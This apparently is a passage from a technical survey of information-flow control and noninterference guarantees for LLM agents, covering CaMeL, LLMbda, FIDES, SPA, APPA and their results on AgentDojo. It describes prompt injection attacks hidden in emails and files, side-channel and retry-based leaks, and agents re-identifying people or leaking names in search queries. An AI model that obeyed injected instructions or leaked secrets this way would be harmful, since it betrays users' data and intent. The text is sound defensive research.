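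The result can also depend on which part of a run the tester examines. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 synthetic interviews based on public information about real people, removed the names, and asked agents with web search to identify them. On a sample of 143 interviews, a privacy instruction reduced the average success rate from 75.1 to 21.6 percent. But in 37 percent of the runs where the agent withheld the name, its searches had already returned it. One agent sent the search company two queries containing the person's real name and then gave an empty answer.

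These attacks are also cheap. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, simulated phone location records around the real home and work addresses of 43 volunteers. Their agents correctly named 18 of them, and the attack cost an average of $2.24 and took an average of 17 minutes per person. Such records would have failed a noninterference test long before agents existed, because the locations depended on who carried the phone. Agents have reduced the effort needed to exploit that dependence.

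### Disclosure and noninterference

These experiments leave little doubt that agents combine permitted information to make inferences and pass them on, often when nobody asked for them. But noninterference concerns what would have happened with a different secret, and most of the studies do not make that comparison. Patil and colleagues pair a sensitive question with a harmless one, and InferLink pairs different requests about the same data, but neither changes only the secret.

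A disclosed conclusion can therefore be weaker evidence of a leak than it seems. Suppose an assistant writes "may be looking for another job" whenever an employee has lunch with someone from outside the company. TOP-Bench would record a leak in the case with the recruiter, but the manager would learn nothing about the employee's plans, because the assistant writes the same line after lunch with a supplier. Such blanket guesses are unlikely to explain a rate of 88.6 percent across 1,000 varied cases. However, a tester would have to change the facts behind the conclusion and run the agent again to rule them out in a particular case.

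The Netflix experiment comes closer to a direct demonstration because it has many possible secrets and a known probability of success by chance. If the agent's answer did not depend on whose ratings it received, the agent would pick the right record about once in 1,000 attempts. It picked the right record 79.2 percent of the time, so its answer depends strongly on the person's identity.

A low leakage rate also does not prove noninterference, because a judge looking for a particular conclusion can miss other signs of the secret. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) compares the outputs of the model Qwen3-8B under five secret conditions. A single list of numbers, produced for an unrelated task, was enough to identify the condition in 77.2 percent of trials, compared with 20 percent by chance. Only about 2 percent of the lists contained the secret PIN, so a search for it would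 have flagged almost none of them. When the task was to list whole numbers from 1 to 10, the lists were nearly identical and detection fell to chance.

Comparing runs with different secrets can also produce false alarms. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) reports on 244 pairs of runs that differed only in the secret and in which a judge had found no disclosure. A classifier that used features of the agents' behaviour to tell the runs apart was right at best 56.6 percent of the time. This was significantly better than chance, but the researchers traced it to the way they had generated the data. They concluded that a definitive test would need a random order of generation or several runs for each scenario. An agent that samples its text needs repeated runs anyway, because even identical runs can differ, as *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) explains for security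 verdicts. A violation therefore has to be detected statistically.

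## Noninterference for programs that call a language model

Comparing runs can show that an agent leaks, but not that it never will, because the next run may take an untested path. A proof can cover every run if the designer writes the agent in a programming language whose rules prevent leaks. Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus as such a language. Their first version, from February 2026, assumes that a model always gives the same response to the same conversation. Their July 2026 revision drops this assumption and proves a form of probabilistic noninterference for programs in the language.

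### CaMeL: planning before reading

Much of the motivation came from CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans the task without seeing untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads that data but cannot call tools.

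CaMeL develops this idea by having the privileged model write its plan as a Python program, which passes untrusted data to the quarantined model (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks security policies before every tool call (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025).

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a meeting reminder to whoever sent the latest email. The agent writes its plan before any model reads the email, so a sentence hidden in the email cannot turn the reminder into a cancellation. The plan still needs an address from the email, so the hidden sentence can influence which address the quarantined model extracts. The interpreter therefore marks the address as untrusted, and a policy can restrict what the agent sends there.

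The CaMeL paper describes the property its system should have but does not prove that the system has it, and calls formalisation a "crucial direction" for later work. Garby and colleagues found several places where CaMeL's labels fail to follow the data. For example, inserting an untrusted value into text makes the value count as trusted.

### Labels on conversations and generated code

LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language for computing with functions, with operations on conversations. A program can send a prompt, receive the model's response, clear the conversation, or fork it, which means working on a temporary copy and then discarding it. To quarantine a piece of text, a program forks the conversation, clears the copy, uses it to ask the model about the text, and keeps only the response.

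Every value has a label. In the simplest version, a label can contain two marks, "secret" and "untrusted". Data with the secret mark is high and everything else is low. A value computed from several others receives all of their marks.

The conversation also has a label. Once a program sends the model something secret, the whole conversation becomes secret, and so does every later response in it. LLMbda does not try to work out which words of a response depend on the secret. A response can be low only if its conversation contains nothing secret, so small effects of a secret on the model's wording do not matter. This avoids a difficulty that *GIF* (2026) raises, that noninterference is too strong for language models because any word may slightly affect any later one. An agent could read a confidential calendar in a forked conversation and then write a briefing in the original one, but any conclusion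 it carried across would still be labeled secret.

The drawback is label creep, in which more and more of an agent's data is labeled high as the agent works. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports, from simulations, that a better arrangement of agents reduces label creep but cannot prevent it.

The model's response may be a program that the agent runs immediately. LLMbda keeps a label for the current point in the program, which records what influenced whether execution reached that point. Generated code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it, and everything it computes receives at least that label. Code from a secret conversation therefore cannot produce a low value, even if an attacker controls all of the code.

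A tool enforces a policy by checking the labels of its inputs and stopping the run if the labels violate the policy. In Garby and colleagues' banking agent, a label lists the sources that influenced a value and the parties who may read that value. The payment tool requires that no untrusted source has influenced the choice of recipient, and that the recipient may read the amount, subject and date.

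### The branch not taken

Labels that follow data step by step can still miss a leak that Fenton and Denning studied in the 1970s. Consider this program, in which only the secret is high at the start:

1. Set x and y to 1.
2. If the secret is 1, set x to 0.
3. If x is 1, set y to 0.
4. Show y to the low user.

The final value of y always equals the secret. Suppose the system marks x as high when step 2 changes it, because that change depends on the secret:

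| Secret | x after step 2 | Label of x | y shown | Label of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Low | 0 | Low |
| 1 | 0 | High | 1 | Low |

If the secret is 0, step 2 changes nothing, so x stays low and step 3 can change y without raising its label. If the secret is 1, x is high but step 3 does nothing, so y again stays low. The system misses the leak because it updates labels only on the branch the program takes, while the branch it doesn't take also carries information.

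Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, call a variable like x "partially leaked" because its label is private in one run and public in another. An established remedy, the no-sensitive-upgrade check, stops a program when it tries to change a low variable at a point it reached because of a secret. Here, the program would stop at step 2 if the secret is 1.

LLMbda applies this check to conversations. In one example, a program tells the model that x is false, then, only if a secret is true, tells it to set x to true, and finally asks for x. LLMbda stops the program when it tries to send the second message, because the conversation is low but the decision to send the message is high. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter omits this check.

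The check leaves a smaller leak. The program stops for one secret and finishes for the other, so an observer who can tell whether it finished learns the secret bit. Preventing this would require much stricter rules, such as a ban on loops whose length depends on a secret, so most information-flow systems accept the leak. Their guarantees are termination-insensitive, which means they allow secrets to affect whether a program finishes.

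### Comparing runs that may not finish

Garby and colleagues first define when two states look alike to an observer. The states must match except in values whose labels hide them from the observer, and their conversations must be either identical or both hidden.

The probability of each visible outcome is again the sum of the probabilities of the runs that produce it. These sums total less than 1 if some runs stop at a failed check or run forever, and the shortfall is the probability of not finishing. Ordinary probabilistic noninterference would require any two starting states that look alike to give exactly the same probabilities, including the same shortfall.

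The weaker condition requires only that the two distributions be compatible. This means that some third distribution, with a total of at most 1, gives every visible outcome at least as much probability as either of them does. The smallest candidate takes the larger of the two probabilities for each outcome:

| Outcome | Under one secret | Under the other | Larger probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
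| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No finish | 0.10 | 0.05 | Not counted |

The larger probabilities add up to exactly 1, so the distributions are compatible. Unfinished runs can account for the whole difference between them, because both distributions would be 0.50 for A and 0.50 for B if the unfinished runs had all ended in B under the first secret and in A under the other.

Now suppose that every run finishes, and that A and B each have probability 0.5 under one secret, but 0.6 and 0.4 under the other. The larger probability is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and these add up to 1.1. The distributions are not compatible, because there are no unfinished runs to account for the difference. For programs that always finish, the condition is the same as exact probabilistic noninterference.

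Garby and colleagues also prove a limit on how far compatible distributions can differ. They measure the distance between two distributions as half the sum of the differences between their probabilities for finished outcomes. In the first example, the distance is

½ (|0.50 − 0.45| + |0.40 − 0.50|) = 0.075.

The limit is the average probability of not finishing, which is

½ (0.10 + 0.05) = 0.075.

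Let M be the sum of the larger probabilities. The distance always equals M minus the average probability of finishing. Compatibility means that M is at most 1, which limits the distance to 1 minus that average. Here M is exactly 1, so the distance reaches the limit.

The distance leaves out what an observer learns from a run that doesn't finish. In this example, an unfinished run is twice as likely under the first secret, so seeing one doubles the odds in favour of that secret.

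Garby and colleagues first tried to ignore unfinished runs by requiring each result to have the same probability among finished runs whatever the secret, but this turned out to be the wrong condition. Suppose a program flips a fair coin with sides A and B. It loops forever if the coin shows A and the secret is 1, and otherwise returns the coin's result. The program returns B with probability 0.5 for either secret, but among finished runs the probability of B is 0.5 if the secret is 0 and 1 if the secret is 1. The rejected definition would count this difference as a leak through the result, although the secret affects only whether the program finishes.

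The compatibility condition accepts this program, but an observer who sees A learns that the secret is 0, since the program never returns A if the secret is 1. The condition is therefore reassuring only if runs rarely fail to finish.

### The theorem and what Lean checked

The main theorem states that every LLMbda program satisfies this condition for observers at every level, as long as the program doesn't deliberately change labels. The theorem makes no assumption about how well the model behaves.

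The proof constructs the third distribution from an altered run of the program that replaces any computation with an empty value as soon as its label becomes too high for the observer. Skipping a computation cannot stop the program from finishing, so every visible outcome is at least as probable as in the original run. Two starting states that look alike to the observer give the same probabilities, because the altered run never uses the data that differs between them. These probabilities total at most 1, so the altered run provides the distribution that compatibility requires.

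Geoffrey Smith and Rafael Alpízar used a similar argument in *Non-termination and secure information flow* (2011), where they removed all the high computations from the text of a program. Their method does not work directly for agents, because some of an agent's code does not exist until the model writes it.

A useful agent sometimes has to trust a value that came from an untrusted source. In one example, the quarantined model reads an email and picks a category from a fixed list, and the agent uses the category as the subject of its reply. LLMbda's "endorse" operation removes the untrusted mark from a value but keeps the secret mark. If the list has n categories, an attacker who controls the email can then influence which one the agent uses by at most log₂ n bits.

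A second theorem, which Garby and colleagues call insulated, covers programs that endorse data. It guarantees that endorsement cannot help anyone extract secrets, whatever the untrusted data contains, but not that the agent will act sensibly on the data it endorses.

Garby and colleagues checked both theorems in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They also wrote their interpreter in Lean and proved that it produces each outcome with the probability the definition assigns. The proof about the interpreter rules out the kind of mismatch between design and code that they found in CaMeL.

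The proofs do not cover how developers label data or where they place checks in tools. They also assume that the model's response depends only on the conversation it receives and on chance. If the company hosting the model carried information between conversations, for instance through a memory feature, forking a conversation would no longer isolate it.

*PACE* (2026) describes a defence that can inspect and block calls between an agent and its tools but cannot see inside the tools. It treats probabilistic noninterference as a standard for comparison, "not a property we claim". LLMbda, by contrast, can offer a theorem because the whole agent is a program in its language. An organisation with an existing agent would have to rewrite it in that language to get the same guarantee.

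### How repeated attempts enlarge the leak

People often justify the exception for unfinished runs by arguing that whether a program finishes reveals at most one bit. This is correct for a deterministic program that runs once and gives its result at the end. Chong points out in lecture slides that the definition implicitly assumes an attacker ignores runs that don't finish.

An attacker who can rerun the program may learn a new bit each time. Birgisson and Sabelfeld, in *Multi-run security*, consider a program that lets the attacker choose one bit of the secret and runs forever if that bit is 1. Each run satisfies the termination-insensitive condition, but the attacker can recover the whole secret by trying one bit after another. In their experiment, a program that had passed an established information-flow checker leaked one bit per second, fast enough to reveal a credit card number within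 a minute.

A program that produces output as it runs can leak more than one bit even in a single run. In *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, Askarov, Hunt and colleagues describe a program that counts upwards in its public output and stops making progress when it reaches the secret number. In their test, the program revealed a 32-bit secret in under six seconds. They estimated that a 50-bit card number would take about 18 and a half days, and considered the attack infeasible for a 128-bit encryption key.

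They also proved that if a deterministic program satisfies their version of the condition, a single run cannot leak much faster than this. If the secret is N uniformly random bits, watching t outputs improves an attacker's chance of guessing it by at most t/2ᴺ. This bound protects an encryption key very well, but it gives no protection to the existence of a deal, which is a single bit.

Agents often retry after an error. CaMeL runs its retry loop outside the interpreter that checks its policies, and each new attempt starts without labels, even though earlier error messages influenced it. If a secret determines whether an attempt fails, the failure can leak one bit to the next attempt, and further retries can leak more. CaMeL censors error messages to limit this, but Garby and colleagues note that the censorship has no formal guarantee.

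In LLMbda, the retry loop is part of the program, so labels persist from one attempt to the next. A failed label check ends the whole run, and the program cannot catch the error. But the theorem does not limit what an observer learns if someone restarts the agent. Suppose an agent writes a weekly briefing and fails a label check only in weeks when it comes across a deal. The recipient could learn about each deal from a missing briefing.

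Birgisson and Sabelfeld propose stricter rules that stop secret and attacker-controlled data from jointly affecting whether a program finishes. Under these rules, an attacker learns at most one bit about an unchanged secret across all runs, but one bit is enough to reveal whether there is a deal. Bay and Askarov, in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, also argue that untrusted code needs a stronger condition, because its author may deliberately exploit whether the program makes progress. Their argument applies to an agent if an attacker can influence the code the agent generates.

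### Results on banking tasks

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori to find out whether an agent can remain useful under these rules, and tested it on banking tasks from *AgentDojo* (2024), a prompt injection benchmark. Randori first tries out programs on made-up data, so it can correct errors without learning anything from the real account. It then writes a final program and runs it on the real data.

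The test combined 16 user tasks with nine attacks and repeated each of the 144 combinations three times. Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. Some of CaMeL's attack runs did not complete, so its totals vary:

| System | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
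| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

With a third model, Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 75 percent of tasks and blocked every attack. The two attacks that succeeded against Randori in tests with the other models involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. Labels can block every payment that depends on the file, but they don't show whether the bill is genuine.

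*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) identifies a related flaw in the benchmark. An attack can overwrite the bill that the agent needs, so task completion under attack can fall even if the agent handles the attack correctly.

The results are better evidence that Randori remains useful with its label checks than that the checks improve security. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs an action that the agent's plan would never include, so separating planning from reading usually stops the attack without any labels. Even with its policy checks off, CaMeL allowed only five successful attacks in 622 runs.

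Randori completed up to twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policy checks, but the comparison is not entirely fair because Randori's policies are less strict. The margins of error are also large because there were only 16 tasks. For GPT-5.2, they are about 19 percentage points for Randori and 27 for CaMeL, and the two ranges overlap. Endorsement probably explains part of the difference, since Randori completed fewer tasks without it.

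The benchmark measures whether an attacker can make the agent do something harmful. It does not test whether someone reading the agent's ordinary answers could infer a restricted fact, so only the theorem provides evidence on that question.

### Inferring facts from several sources

If the restricted fact is in data marked secret, the theorem protects against inference by combination. It covers everything the observer can see at the end of a run, so combining several low results reveals nothing about high data beyond what the observer can learn from runs that don't finish.

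The guarantee suits a recipient who sees only the final result. It does not protect secrets from the agent or from the company hosting the model, because LLMbda sends the model the whole conversation whatever its label. Protecting secrets from a search engine that receives queries during the run requires a stronger guarantee. Askarov and colleagues show that a condition on final results alone would accept a program that publishes its secret and then runs forever. LLMbda treats tools and data sources as part of the program, and Garby and colleagues list the lack of more general interaction with outside tools as a limitation.

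In an office with open calendars, LLMbda has the same gap as other labelling systems, because it labels a conclusion drawn from two low calendars as low. The theorem compares only starting states that have the same low data, so it does not compare a week that has four meetings under a code name to a week that lacks them.

The theorem would apply if the program included the booking of meetings, with the deal as a high input. A simpler option is to mark both calendars as secret by hand, which would also keep ordinary appointments out of the briefing.

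## Allowing some information out: release rules and weaker guarantees

A login page has to reveal whether a password is right, which violates noninterference. Fredrikson's *Lecture Notes on Relaxing Noninterference* gives the example of a program that outputs 1 if a user's guess equals a stored PIN and 0 otherwise. The PIN is high, while the guess and the output are low. If the guess is 1234, the output is 1 for the PIN 1234 and 0 for every other PIN, so changing the high input changes what the low user sees. Labelling the output high would restore noninterference, but then the low user could never see the result.

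Label creep causes the same problem for agents, since an agent that reads a confidential file and an untrusted web page normally carries both restrictions for the rest of the run. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary agent on AgentDojo with no attacks. Label checks reduced the share of tasks it completed from 98.8 to 37.5 percent in banking and from 93.3 to 20 percent in the Slack messaging service.

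A usable condition must permit some declassification, the deliberate release of protected information under a rule. The main worry, according to Sabelfeld and Sands in *Declassification*, is that an attacker could exploit the release mechanism to extract more than intended. Three kinds of rule address this by controlling the route that information takes, the content of the release, or the amount released.

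### Release through an approved component

Rushby uses the example of a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. The body of each message must pass through an encryption unit. The header takes a separate bypass because the network's switches must be able to read it. Information may flow from the sender's side to these two components, and from them to the network, but not directly from the sender's side to the network. Such a policy is intransitive because permitting both steps does not imply permitting a direct flow.

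The original purge cannot express a policy that lets information reach a user only through an authorized intermediary. Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference*, describe a machine with a high user H, a low user L and a downgrader D, which is authorized to pass information from H to L. The machine shows L a 1 if H has acted and D has acted afterwards, and a 0 otherwise. After the history H, D, it shows 1. The purge deletes H's action because H may not inform L directly, and after the remaining history, D alone, the machine shows 0. The original condition requires these two outputs to match, so it rejects the machine even though the policy allows what it does.

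Goguen and Meseguer proposed a remedy in 1982, but it was incorrect, and Rushby instead adopted a definition by Haigh and Young. Their intransitive purge, ipurge(w, u), keeps an action if the person performing it may inform the observer u directly, or if later actions in the history form a permitted chain from that person to u. The system is secure if, for every history w and every observer u,

out(w, u) = out(ipurge(w, u), u).

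For the observer L, the history H, D is kept in full because D acts after H and can release what H did. The history D, H is reduced to D because no one acts after H to release what it did.

Ron van der Meyden argues that this definition still admits flows it should exclude. Eggert and colleagues present his counterexample, which we adapt here to an office. Suppose the bankers and the lawyers each have a release officer, who may learn only what that team does and may report to an outside reader. Both teams start work on a company, and then each officer reports that their team has started. The system shows the reader which team started first. The intransitive purge keeps both teams' actions in their original order because a report follows each of them, so the condition accepts the system. Yet neither officer was allowed to know the order, and they could not have worked it out by pooling their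 information. *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (van der Meyden, 2008) states the general principle that the parties able to affect an observer should jointly know whatever that observer knows about others.

His stronger condition, TA-security, calculates the most that each user may know. When user v performs action a after history w, everyone whom v may inform receives news of the action, together with everything that v was permitted to know at that moment:

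ta(wa, u) = (ta(w, u), ta(w, v), a) if v may inform u, and ta(w, u) otherwise.

The system is secure if any two histories with the same ta(w, u) produce the same output for u. In the office, swapping the order in which the teams started leaves the reader's permitted information unchanged, so a system that displays the order fails. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (Eggert and van der Meyden, 2016) states that the condition is equally strong against an observer who remembers all earlier outputs, and extends it to permissions that change over time, for example when a company announces a deal.

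Neither version limits what an approved component releases, which Rushby treats as a separate problem. If a human reviewer stands between the agent and the recipient of the briefing, these conditions can guarantee that no information bypasses the reviewer. But the system still satisfies them if the reviewer approves "the deal is moving". The conditions also let observers combine approved releases. If one approved component releases a coin flip r and another releases r XOR s, an observer who receives both can compute s. TA-security allows this because it counts everything the two components know as permitted information.

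### Comparing runs that agree on the release

Another approach specifies the content of the release. Let R(h) be the value that the policy releases when the high input is h. Noninterference with declassification compares two high inputs only if they have the same released value. In its probabilistic form, it requires that for any low inputs l and any low view v,

if R(h) = R(h′), then P(v | h, l) = P(v | h′, l).

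For the login page, R is whether the guess was right. If someone guesses 1000, the answer is "wrong" whether the PIN is 1234 or 5678, so the person must see the same thing in both cases. A program that added "but the first digit is correct" would fail, because it would show this for 1234 but not for 5678.

*Violet* (Ascari, D'Osualdo and colleagues, 2026), a logic for proving programs secure, expresses this as conditional independence, meaning that once the released value is known, the low outputs must not narrow down the high input any further. In the paper's example, a policy releases the last two bits of a secret number, and the program outputs the last bit. This is secure because numbers with the same last two bits also have the same last bit. A program that output the third bit from the end would fail, because 0 and 4 agree on the last two bits but differ on the third. Violet considers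 only which values are possible, not how likely they are. It therefore has the same weakness as nondeducibility when applied to an agent that samples its text, and the equation above is the better test for such an agent.

A rule about what may be released can still allow a release at the wrong time. If Ascari and colleagues' program outputs the last bit before the official release, it still satisfies the condition when checked at the end of the run. Similarly, a policy that allows news of a deal to be released on Friday would also allow a briefing that revealed it on Tuesday. Ascari and colleagues fix this by requiring the condition to hold after every step, counting only what the program has released so far.

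This kind of rule does not prevent inference by combination. Suppose a policy for the salary database releases the two totals that differ by one employee's salary. The condition then compares only databases that agree on both totals, and this employee earns the same in all of them. A program that prints this salary passes, because it reveals nothing that the two totals don't already reveal.

The same happens with calendars if the policy releases everyone's busy hours but not meeting titles. An agent passes if it guesses the deal from the busy hours, but fails if it needs the code name to write the same line, because the code name could change while the busy hours stayed the same. The condition detects an agent that uses more than the policy releases, but whoever writes the policy still has to work out what the releases reveal together.

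### Counting bits

A small permitted release can add up to a large one if an attacker can repeat it. Fredrikson describes a program that tries the PINs 0, 1, 2 and so on until one matches. Each step releases only whether the guess was right, but together the steps reveal the PIN.

Dennis Volpano and Geoffrey Smith studied programs that may release the results of equality tests. They proved that no deterministic program of this kind can reliably copy k-bit secrets for every k if the number of tests grows only polynomially with k, because a failed test eliminates just one of the 2ᵏ candidates. This guarantee depends heavily on the type of test. Finding a four-digit PIN can take 9,999 equality tests, but a program that can test whether the PIN is below a chosen number needs at most 14 tests.

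Fredrikson suggests measuring a leak by how many secrets remain compatible with what the attacker has seen. If N candidates are equally likely at first and n remain, the attacker has gained

log₂(N / n) bits.

A yes-or-no answer that divides the candidates evenly gives one bit. Ten such answers can single out one of 1,024 candidates, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024:

| Secret | Candidates at first | After one answer | After ten answers |
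|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a deal | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Which of 1,024 companies is the target | 1,024 | 512 | 1 |
| A 128-bit encryption key | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁷ | 2¹¹⁸ |

If a limit allows ten bits to leak, the key is hardly weaker, but those bits are enough to identify the takeover target. One bit is enough to reveal whether a deal exists.

Averages make the problem worse. If 5 percent of weeks have a deal, an observer's initial uncertainty about a given week is

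−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits.

An agent that announced every deal would therefore leak only 0.29 bits a week on average. An operator who set a limit of 0.3 bits a week might think it strict, although it permits complete disclosure.

Counting the bits in the outputs is safer than adding up the bits that each output reveals about the secret. With the two tools that return r and r XOR s, each result alone gives 0 bits of information about s, but together they give 1 bit, so adding up what each reveals would miss the leak. Two one-bit results can never reveal more than two bits about anything. A budget on output size therefore limits what an observer can infer by combining outputs, however well the observer reasons, but it must cover everything the observer sees in every run that concerns the same secret. It is useful only if the secret is much larger than the budget.

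### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, an agent system that combines labels with small, typed releases. The labels record who may read a piece of data and whether the data is trusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read text derived from both.

Before a tool call, FIDES can check that any action with serious consequences comes from a context containing only trusted data, and that everyone who receives information through the call has permission to read it.

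FIDES keeps the context from accumulating restrictions by hiding a tool result in a variable when the result's label is stricter than the context's. The planning model receives only the variable's name. If a user asks it to forward three emails to a colleague, it can pass the variable to the messaging tool without processing the emails' contents, so its context's label does not change.

Some tasks require the model to know what a variable contains. Suppose the user asks the agent to look for a meeting request in the latest emails and add the meeting to the calendar:

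1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES stores them in a variable.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads them and answers only yes or no to whether they contain a request.
3. The planning model reads this answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool.

The label of each answer includes its format. A yes-or-no answer ranks below a choice from a list, which ranks below free text, because each format can carry more information than the one before. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted emails, because an attacker can influence the plan by at most one bit. This exception is sensible for prompt injection, but applying it to confidentiality could release an entire secret, such as whether two calendars point to a deal.

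Costa and colleagues formally guarantee explicit secrecy, a confidentiality property weaker than noninterference. It treats the sequence of steps in a run as fixed. Let g be the effect of those steps on the data stored by the tools. For any two stores d and d′ with the same low data, g(d) and g(d′) must also have the same low data, so the steps must not copy high data into low data or compute low data from it.

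Explicit secrecy does not depend on why the agent took the steps it did. Suppose an agent books the large meeting room if the calendars suggest a deal and the small one if they don't. Either booking is a fixed action that copies nothing from the calendars, so both runs satisfy explicit secrecy, but anyone who can see the room list learns whether there is a deal. FIDES would block some such bookings, because whatever the planning model writes after reading a confidential calendar inherits the calendar's label, but the guarantee itself does not exclude them. The guarantee also leaves out timing and the size of network packets, and treats the model as deterministic.

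Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive. In their view, once an agent had called a tool that may read high data, noninterference would essentially bar it from calling any tool that may change low data.

They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model. Without attacks, it completed the following percentages of tasks:

| Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
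|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With checks on, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent, and 16 points more when both used the reasoning model o1. It did worse on travel, where the policies let many tools run in an untrusted context anyway and GPT-4o often failed to use the variables correctly.

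Without checks, 152 prompt injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either, after Costa and colleagues excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policy allowed. The checks therefore provided the security, and the variables recovered some of the lost usefulness.

These results provide little evidence about confidentiality. The tested version created variables only for untrusted data and did not force the second model's answers into a fixed format, so the experiment did not measure the one-bit releases. The researchers also labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks target, which no real operator could do in advance.

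Like other labelling systems, FIDES limits inference from combined sources only when those sources are restricted, so it does not help in an office with open calendars.

### Restrictions that build up

Labels can also carry over from one request to the next. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to save the details of an invoice on Monday and to pay it on Tuesday. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, the danger appears only on Tuesday. SPA saves every result with its label. On Tuesday, the planning model sees a description of the saved result but not its contents. A separate program then carries out the plan, using the contents with their original label. A note that an agent made last week from a confidential calendar would therefore remain confidential.

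For each request, the model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and a checker then tracks the labels through it. Steps inside a branch inherit the label of the condition that leads to them. If the booking tool may receive only public information, SPA therefore rejects the plan to choose a meeting room based on whether there is a deal, although explicit secrecy permits that plan. The checker decides before the agent reads this week's calendars, so a rejection cannot reveal what they contain.

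However, SPA's output can leak information through the marker that replaces text the user is not allowed to see. Under the design Girrens and Wang describe, a plan that displays such text only in weeks with a deal would show the marker only in those weeks, revealing the deal. They present a checking algorithm but no noninterference theorem that would rule this out.

The checks also reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. On AgentDojo, completion fell from 53.0 to 29.0 percent and attack success from 0.4 percent to zero. On a version with several connected requests, completion fell from 62.5 to 35.3 percent and attack success from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Planning before reading had already stopped nearly every attack, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that these attacks hardly test the delayed effects that SPA should prevent. For inference by combination, SPA keeps the labels of both calendars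 for as long as it keeps the data, but it has the same gap as FIDES if the calendars are open.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on what an agent can do after a label check blocks one of its calls. Labels in APPA only become stricter as the agent reads, and the paper proves that further reading can never lift a block that a label caused. Instead, someone with authority can approve that exact call once, or a registered program can remove the sensitive parts of the data. If the call was blocked because an earlier step was missing, the agent can complete that step.

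The agent can also avoid a stricter label by reading the data in a temporary branch. The branch starts with a copy of the conversation and its label, and takes on the restrictions of whatever it reads. The branch can return its result in a format the main agent set beforehand, such as a ticket number, a severity level and the name of a component. If the operator's policy accepts results in this format, the main agent keeps its old label.

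We can count what such a result might carry. With 65,536 possible ticket numbers, four severity levels and eight components, it has

16 + 2 + 3 = 21 bits,

enough to single out one of about two million possibilities. Kravchenko and colleagues recognise that even a choice from a short list is a "low-bandwidth channel", and leave it to the operator to decide how far to trust the result and who may read it. Their theorems do not limit how many branches an agent may open, so the total can grow.

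APPA's designers describe its guarantee as authorised and audited release, "not general noninterference". It ensures that every call that violates a release requirement has a recorded approval for that call alone. APPA also keeps a log of completed actions, shared by all branches, and a tool can require that a certain action has not yet happened. If the calendar tools record each read in this log, an operator could use it to stop the agent from opening the legal team's calendar after the banker's. This limits inference from combined sources, but only for pairs that someone has thought to name.

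On 20 simulated corporate workflows, APPA completed 87 to 91 percent of tasks with three models, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. With one of the models, completion fell to 56.5 percent without branches and to 35.0 percent without suggested remedies, still with no successful attacks. This is good evidence that the recovery methods make strict checks more usable. The comparison with FIDES, which completed 36 to 46 percent of tasks and let 26 to 35 percent of attacks succeed, is much weaker because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and left out several rules that the workflows test, such as those about a message's exact recipient.

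*GIF* addresses the accumulation of labels by measuring how strongly each passage in the context influences the output, so that a policy can concentrate on the strong influences. A language model represents each token, a word or part of one, as a list of numbers. GIF considers small random changes to these numbers for one passage and estimates how much information the next token would carry about the changes. To make this calculable, it approximates the model by a channel with Gaussian noise, for which the information has a known formula. If only one direction of change matters, the formula is

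½ log₂(1 + τa²),

where τ is the variance of the changes and a is the sensitivity of the output to them. If τa² is 3, the passage carries 1 bit, and if it is 15, the passage carries 2 bits.

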